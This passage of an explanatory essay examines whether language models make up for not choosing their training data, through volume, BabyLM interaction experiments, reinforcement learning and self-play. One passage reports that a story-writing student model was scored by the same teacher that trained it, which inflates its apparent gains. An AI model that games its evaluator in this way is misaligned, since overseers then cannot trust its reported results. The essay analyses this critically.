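The most direct test comes from Google DeepMind. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city and recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer. They then asked again, with the earlier answer either visible or replaced by "xx". Some of the repeated questions also included advice attributed to a second model, and others included no new information.

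Without advice, the confidence of Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, stayed about the same when its earlier answer was hidden. When that answer was visible, its confidence was about 0.21 too high on average, and it never changed its answer. Across all conditions, with and without advice, it changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the earlier answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Simple copying doesn't explain this, because the model switched 74.5% of the time when the researchers replaced its answer to an easy question about even numbers with the wrong one.

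They then told the model that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. A rational reasoner would do the reverse, because another model's answer is some new evidence and one's own is none. Treating one's own answer as evidence is the error that Ortega and colleagues warn about, but its cause may not be the one they give. If the model read all text as the work of informed people, the other model's answer should have persuaded it too. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency. They also found an opposite tendency to overreact to contrary advice, which lowered the model's confidence about two and a half times as much as Bayes' rule would justify.

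People make a similar mistake. Kumaran and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants judged the general direction of some moving dots, then estimated it precisely. The first judgement biased the second. A child who chooses her own experience may therefore still delude herself, though she sees what her choices lead to.

Models also treat errors differently depending on whose turn contains them. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted errors such as "1 + 1 is 3" either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Across 14 models not trained in step-by-step reasoning, the chance of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's reply. At that average, a model that recovered from 60% of the errors in users' messages would recover from about 21% of the same errors in its own replies.

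This effect is large, but the models had not written the planted errors. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them to the user's message, where the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. That is a lower bound on how often they miss an error they could have caught. Part of the gap may also arise because models see replying to a statement in the user's message as their task.

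Ordinary conversations are closer to the frog problem, because users often explain what they want in stages and the model has to guess the rest. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes how an early misreading stays in the text and keeps affecting the answers after the user corrects it. Deleting the model's own earlier replies recovers much of the lost accuracy. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), an AI classifier found this kind of interference in about 14% of the turns in a set of real conversations. In one, the user added a new place to a story and the model confused it with an earlier one. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models stuck to their previous reasoning about as strongly when it was bad as when it was good. Self-delusion would produce this, but so would a habit of repeating nearby text.

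Made-up facts also come in runs. Chakrabarti (2026, *Reliability Scales Inversely*) checked the claims in long answers from a family of open models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after a false or unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion weights, it was 1.71 times as likely. About 29% of the larger model's claims were unsupported when they followed a supported claim, which implies about 50% after an unsupported one. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but the share of supported claims in their answers mostly rose with size. The runs could also occur because some parts of a subject are obscure, and a model will get several facts there wrong whatever it has just written. Chakrabarti compared claims within the same answers, which removes differences between subjects but not between parts of the same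 subject.

### Whether training on their own interactions helps

Models trained to reason at length, usually with reinforcement learning, show little or none of the gap Tsui found between correcting their own errors and correcting the user's. The theory predicts this, because reinforcement learning gives a model its own answers and their results. But Tsui also reduced the gap by 76% in a model with 8 billion weights by fine-tuning it on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections. Another model wrote the examples, so the improvement came from a fixed corpus. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3% with no training. The models could evidently already detect the errors but did not usually check for them.

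The gap can also persist after reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason first. When its own reply contained a planted error, the 14-billion-weight version reached the right answer 84.3% of the time if it reasoned first and 11.7% if it answered directly, with the same weights in both cases. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that several training methods improve self-correction, but none explains why writing an error makes it harder to detect.

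*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) comes closer to training on a model's own interactions. It studies agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, which tend to copy their earlier responses as if these were examples to follow. The method collects two responses to the same situation, one written with a long history and one with a short history, and trains the model to prefer the second. This reduced the copying and improved performance across eight test environments and a research task. However, the training signal only favored less repetition, so it didn't teach the model whether its earlier actions had worked.

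The evidence on language models is therefore limited. They give their own earlier statements too much weight in several settings, but self-delusion is only one possible cause. None of these experiments measured a language model's error before and after training on the results of its own actions. Douglas and colleagues made that comparison in their padlock experiment, but left full-scale language models to future work.

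## Whether more data makes up for chosen data

During pretraining, a language model doesn't choose its data or see the results of its own actions, but it reads far more text than any child hears. Some researchers argue that this volume makes up for the lack of choice, because a large enough corpus should contain answers to most of the questions a learner would have asked.

### Words heard and words read

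Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, put a child's input at 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, or 24 to 84 million words by age 12. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, extrapolate from the same study to between 100 million and a billion words by 13. The top of that range would take 77 million words a year, eleven times the highest annual figure, so the lower estimate is more plausible.

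The Korean company Upstage trained its model Solar Open 2 on about 12 trillion tokens, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). That is roughly 9 trillion words, since a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. Yann LeCun has put the figure for a large language model at about 30 trillion words, The Decoder reports.

| Training text | Approximate words | Multiple of what a child hears by age 12 |
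|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 4 trillion | 49,000 to 172,000 |
| Solar Open 2 | 9 trillion | 107,000 to 375,000 |
| LeCun's figure | 30 trillion | 357,000 to 1,250,000 |

Warstadt and colleagues write that models need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text as children, while Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, write that they need 100,000 to 1 million times as much. The first range fits models trained on a few hundred billion words, and the second is closer to current models.

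The ratio also isn't a like-for-like comparison, because a large model learns law, programming and dozens of languages as well as grammar. In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, the winning models trained on at most 100 million words but outscored Meta's Llama 2, which trained on trillions, on the organisers' tests of grammar and language understanding. Much of the extra text is therefore probably needed for knowledge that a 12-year-old doesn't have.

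### Counting what a child sees

LeCun argues that counting words leaves out most of a child's data, and says in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* that "a four-year-old has seen as much training data as the biggest LLMs." He says in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, which is 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, about $10^{14}$ bytes have reached the child's brain. (The Decoder gives 20 megabytes a second, but that rate would make the total ten times larger.) LeCun puts all the text on the internet at roughly $10^{14}$ bytes too, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, and a person would need about 400,000 years to read it.

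One objection is that most of those bytes repeat one another. A child who looks at a kitchen wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns very little from them. Uncompressed high-definition film takes about 190 megabytes a second, but a streaming service can send it at less than one megabyte a second because each frame is nearly the same as the last. Text compresses much less. But the eye also compresses the image before sending it to the brain, since each eye has over 100 million light receptors and only about a million nerve fibres. Nobody knows exactly how much redundancy remains.

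LeCun's own theory of learning strengthens the objection. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that trying to predict the next frames of a video fails because the video contains too much unpredictable detail, so a learner has to find an abstract representation that leaves such detail out. If a good learner discards most of the bytes, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there was to learn.

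Vision also can't explain how children learn language from so few words. Hu and colleagues point out that blind children learn language largely without trouble, although sight seems to speed up word learning. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that comparisons like LeCun's should include blind and deafblind people, and should also count the images that models train on. LeCun argues that blind children take in data by touch.

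His calculation weakens the case for choice. If a child receives as much data as a large model, volume alone might explain what she knows about objects and space, and her control over where she looks might add little. But because she has that control, the data reaching her eyes is itself chosen, so we can't tell from the total whether volume or choice explains what she knows.

### How error falls as data grow

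When developers train larger and larger models on more and more text, the error in predicting the next token falls along a smooth curve called a power law. Leaving out a similar term for the size of the model, the error after $D$ tokens is

$$L(D)=E+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the error that no amount of data removes, because people don't write perfectly predictable sentences. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and estimated $E=1.69$, $B=410.7$ and $\beta=0.28$.

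For the 12 trillion tokens of Solar Open 2, the second term comes to about 0.089. Halving it would take $2^{1/0.28} \approx 12$ times as much text, or roughly 140 trillion tokens. The model would then give the correct next token about 4.6% more probability on average. This is only an illustration, because the formula comes from other models and other text. The exponent is also uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same experiments in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* and got about 0.37. With that exponent, halving the term would take about 6.5 times as much text, or roughly 80 trillion tokens.

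In the cut-off problem, halving the error took twice as many random examples but only one more question chosen by the learner. A language model's error falls much more slowly than in either case, following a power law under which the model needs several times as much text for the same proportional gain. But a small fall in prediction error can go with a large gain on some task, so the power law doesn't directly show how much extra text improves a model's abilities.

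A random example teaches a learner less as it improves, because the learner is more likely to get it right already. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analysed a simple learner mathematically and showed that discarding the less informative examples can make error fall exponentially with the number kept, rather than as a power law, provided the share kept shrinks as the collection grows. The learner should keep the hard examples when data is plentiful and the easy ones when it is scarce. In their experiments with image classifiers, error fell faster than a power law, as predicted. This method reduces the training needed but not the data collection, because someone still has to collect the whole set before discarding most of it.

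Later work on web-scale data found smaller gains. Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *D4*, removed near-duplicates from web text and spread the selection over different kinds of document. This made training a language model with 6.7 billion weights about 20% more efficient. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found that the best examples lose their value when a model sees them repeatedly, so a long training run eventually does better with fresh examples of lower quality. The large savings in pretraining described earlier, such as Fan and Jaggi's, depended on developers deciding what the model should be good at.

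### Testing small models on a child's ration

The BabyLM competitions limit training text to roughly the amount a child gets, at most 100 million words or 10 million in a smaller division, and let researchers change everything else. If children learn efficiently because they choose their input or interact, models that do the same should win.

Many entrants tried curriculum learning, which means ordering the training text helpfully, for example from simple to complex. Warstadt and colleagues report that most of these attempts failed. Feng and colleagues had also found no benefit from ordering children's real conversations by the child's age. Order within a conversation mattered a little more. Shuffling the sentences inside each one lowered the grammar score from 78.3% to 77.3% and the word-meaning score by more. A model seems to learn more from a question and its answer when they are next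 to each other.

In 2025 the organisers added a division in which the model could learn from a teacher, a larger language model that corrected or scored what the student wrote. The student could write up to 100 million words of its own. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, give these averages of scores on language tasks and on resemblance to human language use:

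| Model | How it learned | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ordinary pretraining | 36.2 |
| GPT-2 | Corrections from a teacher | 37.3 |
| GPT-2 | Stories scored by a teacher (the winner) | 37.6 |
| GPT-BERT | Ordinary pretraining | 43.5 |

Interaction added at most 1.4 points when the network design stayed the same, while a better network and training objective added 7.3 without any interaction. The winner's gain came entirely from its human-resemblance score. On the language tasks it scored 54.4, below plain GPT-2's 55.4. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as pretraining on ordinary text.

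The winning entry was a story-writing experiment by Mayer Martins and colleagues. A student pretrained on 90 million words wrote short continuations of "Once upon a time, in a faraway land", and the teacher, a Llama model, scored each one for readability, coherence and creativity. After reinforcement learning on these scores, the student's stories rated higher than those of a model pretrained on 500 million words without feedback. Mayer Martins and colleagues therefore conclude that 1 million words of interaction had the same effect as 410 million words of pretraining.

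That figure makes the method look better than it is. The million words can't include the student's own writing, because it wrote 331,200 stories and that would leave three words per story. The teacher that gave the final ratings had also given the training scores, so the student had been trained to score well with its final judge. On other tests, the student pretrained on 900 million words barely changed. Its score for keeping track of objects in a story rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, and its score on a set of reading tasks fell by 0.7 points. A student pretrained on only 20 million words still scored almost zero after the feedback, so enough pretraining has to come first.

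Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, come closest to separating a learner's own attempts from the help it gets. In one of every four training steps, their GPT-2 student could continue a sentence itself, train on a teacher's continuation of the same sentence, or do both, with a reward that depended on how advanced the text was for the student's stage of training. They counted the steps until the model's surprise at common words had fallen halfway from its highest to its lowest level:

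| In addition to ordinary pretraining | Training steps to learn a word halfway |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 870 |
| The student's own attempts | 790 |
| The teacher's examples | 400 |
| Both | 130 |

The student learned words much faster when its own attempts were combined with a teacher's examples, but the attempts did little alone. The advantage shrank with stricter definitions of learning a word. Averaged over ten thresholds for counting a word as learned, learning took about 1,510 steps with neither attempts nor examples and 890 with both. Attempts alone were slightly slower than neither, and they were also slower when the models trained on novels instead. The reward came from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, which had been trained on far more text than any child encounters, so part of the speed-up may have come from that model's knowledge rather than the student's practice.

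The organisers have since dropped the separate division for interaction because it attracted too few entries and none of them beat the best models trained on text alone (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Entrants may still use a teacher under the ordinary rules, which count the teacher's words towards the student's limit.

The 2026 workshop meets in late October, so the final ranking isn't known. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) led the new multilingual division when it was submitted, and its lead did not come from interaction. It used a language model to summarise the official English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Together with other changes, such as reading character by character, this put its model 11 points above the baseline. A hundred million words are more useful for training when a model that has read trillions rephrases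 them. *Qwenfant* also cites work showing that some child-directed text lowers scores on standard tests.

These competitions can't show that choice is useless to children. A teacher that scores stories is a poor stand-in for a parent, and a GPT-2 student has no goals that would lead it to seek information. In most entries, the student also writes text but doesn't choose what to find out.

### Through a baby's eyes

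In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of head-camera video from one child, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months, with transcripts of what people said to him. The network learned to match words to scenes. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the same child's video, it picked the right one 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. The video covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours.

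In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on 200 hours of video from one child, without any words. Their best networks averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. A network can evidently learn a good deal from what a baby sees without moving the baby's head or reaching for anything. In *The BabyView dataset* (2024), Long and colleagues collected 493 hours of video from a larger group of children. They found that networks improved with more of this video but still did worse than networks trained on curated images.

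Order matters more in vision than in language. Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sheybani and colleagues, in which networks trained on infants' video performed better when the video was ordered from youngest to oldest than when that order was reversed.

*Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning* (Bambach, Crandall and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence that a child's behaviour improves her data. The researchers put head cameras and eye trackers on toddlers and their parents while they played together with a set of toys in a playroom. They then trained one set of image networks on what the toddlers had seen and another on what the parents had seen. The networks trained on the toddlers' views recognised the toys significantly better. The toddlers' images contained many large, clear views of each toy and also more unusual ones.

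Both people were in the same room with the same toys, so the difference came from how each looked and moved. A network that had done none of the looking still benefited, whereas the riding kittens and the passive Atari networks learned little from another learner's experience. However, the experiment doesn't show that the toddlers' decisions caused the benefit. A toddler has short arms and holds a toy close to her face, so it fills her view whether or not she is curious about it. A robot with a camera near its gripper might collect equally good pictures.

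The toddlers' views probably helped the networks because a clear picture of a toy duck is useful to anyone who needs to recognise ducks, whereas a question is useful mainly to a learner with the same gap in her knowledge. That may be one reason the transcripts of children's conversations made mediocre training text, although their sentences also averaged only about four words, and about 90% of the text came from conversations with children aged two to five.

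### Reading other people's questions

A text corpus reflects many choices that other people made. Someone asked a forum why her bread didn't rise, an engineer tested forty alloys and wrote up the best one, and a textbook writer picked the example that had confused his students. A model trained on this text benefits from these choices without making them. This is an advantage over training on random data, and a child who never reads doesn't have it.

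But each choice suited the person who made it. Suppose a town has 1,000 streets, and people post online about whether their own street floods. A newcomer could ask about her street and get the answer from one reply. If she only reads, and the posts are spread evenly over the streets, she needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance that at least one is about hers. If nine-tenths of the posts are about 100 popular streets and hers is one of the other 900, she needs about 27,000. If the town built her street after the last post, none of the posts will be about it, however many she reads.

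More data can therefore make up for not choosing it, but the more unusual the learner's question, the more data it takes. A corpus of trillions of words almost certainly contains the answer to a common question many times over. A model also has to answer questions from millions of different users, so it benefits from the variety of people who wrote the text.

The model's gaps differ systematically from people's, however, because people rarely write down what every reader already knows. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted words in a large collection of English text and found "murdered" several times as often as "blinked". Readers aren't misled, because they know from experience that blinking is more common. A learner that has only the text must correct for the omission without being able to observe how often people blink. Doubling the corpus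 would double both counts and leave the ratio unchanged.

Outsiders can usually find out how large a training corpus is, but they can seldom check how well its contents were chosen for the model. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited 41 entries for models whose weights are public. Developers had disclosed how much data they used for 37 of them, but had adequately disclosed what subjects the data covered for only three. They had not fully documented the overlap between the training text and the tests used to evaluate the model for any of the entries.

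### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate leaves out low-quality text and allows for training on some text more than once. They expected training runs to reach the size of the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if they kept growing at the same rate.

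Solar Open 2 used about 4% of that stock. LeCun's 30 trillion words are about 40 trillion tokens, or 13% of it. So models of known size hadn't exhausted the supply by mid-2026, though the largest companies don't publish their figures. But the remaining text looks small under the power law. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens would need about 480 trillion to halve its data term, which is more than the central estimate of everything people have written in public. With the higher exponent, it would need 260 trillion, which is nearly all of that estimate.

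Developers can get more out of the text they already have. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as having fresh text, and that further repetition helped less and less. After its main run on 10 trillion tokens, Upstage applied a much stricter quality filter to the same corpus and trained for another trillion tokens on what remained. Developers can also rewrite text with a language model, as Edman and Fraser did. None of these methods can supply an observation that nobody has made. Private documents and video would add new material, and the amount of video is enormous.

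Whether returns are already slowing depends on what one measures. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model so far and described it as a step forward in scaling up pretraining. By OpenAI's figures, it solved 36.7% of the problems in a mathematics competition for American school students, against 9.3% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI's cheaper o3-mini, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, solved 87.3%. Extra pretraining still improved results substantially, but reinforcement learning improved them much more.

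Models have improved quickly since then, but that is weak evidence about the effect of more text, because the later stages of training and the computation models use while answering have also changed. A test would need models that differ only in how much text they were trained on, and developers of the largest models don't publish such comparisons.

### Final ability and data needed

More data can give a model the same final ability as chosen data wherever people have already asked the question and written down a reliable answer. A model doesn't need to repeat the engineer's forty tests to learn which alloy was best. But what people recorded limits what it can learn, and the same limit applies to a reader who chooses what to read, who won't find the newly built street in old posts. More text of the same kind moves a model closer to that limit but not past it. The limit isn't necessarily the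 best human performance, since a model may combine recorded facts in ways that nobody has.

A learner that can't choose its data can make up for this with volume, but it still needs more data. A large model reads at least 50,000 times as many words as a 12-year-old has heard, and even allowing for everything else the model learns, the child learns language much more efficiently. It is far less certain that choice explains the difference. The largest speed-up in Ma and colleagues' experiment was about sevenfold, and it depended on a teacher. Explaining a hundred-thousandfold gap would take about six gains of that size multiplied together. Better network designs, prior knowledge that evolution may have built into the child, and a learning method that gets more from each sentence could all explain the rest.

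## How far reinforcement learning and self-play supply chosen experience

A model can go beyond what people have written if it produces its own data, as language models already do in reinforcement learning. Whether this makes up for the lack of choice in training on fixed data depends on how much of the new data the model determines.

### One round of training

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a typical set-up that used 2,000 mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, the training program drew 128 problems, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, wrote eight attempts at each. A checker gave an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise.

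In GRPO, a widely used training method, the advantage of attempt $i$ compares its reward $r_i$ with the rewards of all eight attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose two of the eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right attempts, even pointless remarks, and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, even good steps. Over thousands of attempts these accidents mostly cancel out, and habits that are more common in right answers, such as checking a total, become more frequent.

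If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The model therefore determines only its attempts, while developers choose the problems, the checker, the number and length of the attempts, and the tools. A model that can run a program and read the output before answering also determines some of what it observes, whereas the models Yue and colleagues studied wrote one answer and got one number back.

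### From human games to self-play

Systems that play games can determine much more of their own experience. In *self-play*, a system generates its training data by playing against copies of itself or setting problems for them. The best-known example is DeepMind's series of Go programs.

AlphaGo's training began with a fixed corpus of about 30 million positions from strong players' games, on which a network learned to predict the move the player made. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made the winning side's moves more likely. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

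AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, used no human games and started by playing random moves. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, and training taught its network to predict the moves that the search favoured and the winner of the game. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on the human games. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught one became the stronger player within a day. This is one of the clearest comparisons between a fixed corpus and self-generated experience, although the self-taught network had roughly a billion positions to learn from and the other had about 30 million. A later version, AlphaZero, also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi through self-play. It played 44 million games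 of chess against itself and then beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155 of 1,000 games and losing six.

Board games suit self-play unusually well. The program has the exact rules, so it can simulate any move. Both players see the whole board, and every game has an undisputed result. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the learner wins about half its games and can learn from nearly every round of training.

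Self-play can still produce a learning trap. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mainly by self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, usually by drawing KataGo into a blunder over a ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo had probably seen few such positions, because neither side steered towards them in self-play.

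Mathematics resembles a board game when a computer can check proofs. Google DeepMind (2024) combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's method to make AlphaProof, which writes proofs in the formal language Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program earned 28 of 42 points, one short of the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

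Few problems have been written in the formal language Lean, so Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to translate about a million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal statements for their system, AlphaProof. A mistranslation does little harm, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. During the Olympiad, AlphaProof also generated variations of the contest problems and trained on its proofs of them until it could prove the original. This took up to three days, while the human contestants had nine hours in total.

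For problems in ordinary language, DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning straight after pretraining. It rewarded the resulting model, R1-Zero, only for right answers and the right format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME, a competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. DeepSeek therefore used a few thousand readable examples for the first fine-tuning stage of R1, whose training alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that the later fine-tuning used about 800,000 samples, made up of the model's own best answers and other material.

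| System | What people supplied | What the system generated |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | The rules and 30 million positions | Games against itself |
| AlphaGo Zero | The rules | 4.9 million games |
| AlphaZero (chess) | The rules | 44 million games |
| AlphaProof | A pretraining corpus and about a million problems | 80 million formal statements and the proofs |
| DeepSeek-R1 | A corpus of 14.8 trillion tokens, thousands of worked examples, the problems | Its attempts, and many of the 800,000 fine-tuning samples |

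AlphaZero needed no human examples because the rules of chess define every legal position and every win. Ordinary language has no rules that define a good answer, so DeepSeek had to start from human text.

### Systems that set their own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained language models on problems the models wrote themselves. Each problem was built around a short Python program. The model had to predict the program's output from its input, find an input that produced a given output, or write a program from a description and some examples. Training started from a single program that returned its input unchanged.

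A round has four steps:

1. The model reads a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one.
2. A computer runs the program. It rejects programs that fail, that use certain risky functions, or that give different outputs when it runs them twice. The output supplies the right answer, so nobody has to write one.
3. The same model attempts the problem several times, and the computer checks the attempts.
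4. Each right attempt earns a reward of 1. The model also earns a reward for having set the problem, equal to the share of attempts that failed, but it gets nothing if all the attempts failed or all succeeded.

With eight attempts, a problem that the model solves once earns 0.875 and one that it solves seven times earns 0.125. If the model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each of $n$ attempts, the average reward for setting it is

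$$(1-p)-(1-p)^n.$$

For eight attempts, this is largest at $p\approx 0.26$, so the rule favours problems that the model solves about one time in four. The children in the worm game similarly picked worms closer and closer to the boundary. The check for random outputs prevents the "noise-seeking" that caused problems in active learning. Without the check, the model could set a problem whose answer depended on a coin flip. It would sometimes guess the answer, and so earn a reward for setting a problem with nothing to learn.

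Zhao and colleagues compared their models with others that had trained on problems written by people. The scores are averages over several tests:

| Starting model (7 billion weights) | Problems used in reinforcement learning | Mathematics | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | None | 27.5 | 52.0 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 8,500 from people (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 38.5 | 54.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57,000 from people (ORZ) | 41.6 | 55.6 | 48.6 |
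| Qwen2.5 | Its own | 38.4 | 55.2 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | None | 23.9 | 56.6 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Its own | 39.1 | 61.6 | 50.4 |

Training on Python puzzles raised the mathematics scores by 11 to 15 points, which is remarkable. Zhao and colleagues' main claim is that their model beat the best earlier one by 1.8 points, but this is less impressive than it looks because their model started from the Coder version and the earlier one from the plain version. Starting from the plain version, training on the model's own problems worked slightly better than training on 8,500 human problems and worse than training on 57,000. With Meta's Llama 3.1, the model's own problems raised the average by 3.2 points and human problems raised it by 4.5.

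The "zero" in the title also refers only to this stage of training. The models could write Python programs because they had read a great many during pretraining. Larger models gained more from the method. The average gain was 5.7 points for models with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion, which suggests that training on self-set problems builds on abilities a model already has.

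Developers of the largest models may already use similar loops. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) suspects that some models have trained on huge numbers of generated puzzles like those in its earlier tests, which ask for the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt had not mentioned it. This shows that the model's training data included such puzzles, but they might have come from ordinary text.

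### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning makes language models solve more problems. Yue and colleagues asked whether it teaches models to solve problems they could not solve before, or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. They collected up to 1,024 attempts per problem and measured the share of problems that a model solved at least once in $k$ attempts. This measure is ordinary accuracy when $k=1$, and when $k$ is large it approximates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

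On the 2,000 training problems, the two measures moved in opposite directions:

| Rounds of training | Right at the first attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The pattern was similar for models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and for programming and problems with pictures. On one set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it. A 7-billion-weight model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once before reinforcement learning and 19 afterwards, all of them among the 23.

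Lucky guesses could inflate these figures. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems whose answers the model could guess without working them out, and read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. Before reinforcement learning, the model had answered seven of these, and in five of the six clear cases at least one solution was sound. The model's wider range before reinforcement learning was therefore not just luck, though the sample is tiny.

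Another comparison is some evidence against the idea that self-generated experience is better than a fixed corpus. A model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its starting model at every $k$. In these experiments, training on a stronger model's fixed set of solutions extended the range of problems the model could solve, while training on its own experience did not.

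The reason lies partly in arithmetic. Training can strengthen only what the model happens to produce. If one attempt in a million succeeds, the chance that 64 attempts include a success is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{64}\approx 0.006\%.$$

Nearly every round then teaches the model nothing about the problem.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 8 attempts | At least one success in 64 attempts |
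|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| One in a million | 0.0008% | 0.006% |

Yue and colleagues add that a pretrained model rarely produces text very different from the kinds it has learned, and when it does, the result is usually nonsense that earns no reward. AlphaZero had far fewer options at each turn than a language model has at each step, and it could start from random play.

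Yue and colleagues' own tables give some reason to doubt that reinforcement learning narrows a model's range rather than leaving it about the same. When they compared six methods on a separate set of 500 competition problems, the trained models solved between 96.4% and 97.4% of them at least once in 256 attempts, and the model without this training solved 96.2%. The narrowing was clearest in the longest run on the 2,000 problems, where accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems between rounds 150 and 450, but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on new ones. By then the model was mostly learning the particular training problems, and it may have lost range for that reason. Yue and colleagues, whose largest tests used 32 billion weights, leave open whether much larger runs would do better.

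The arithmetic also suggests that training on the steps separately first could get round the obstacle. If a problem takes three steps and the model gets each right one time in 100, it solves the whole problem once in a million attempts. If developers first set each step as its own problem, 64 attempts at a step have a 47% chance of at least one success. Once training has raised the success rate on each step to one in two, the model solves the whole problem once in eight attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that training on suitably ordered tasks can take a model beyond its starting point.

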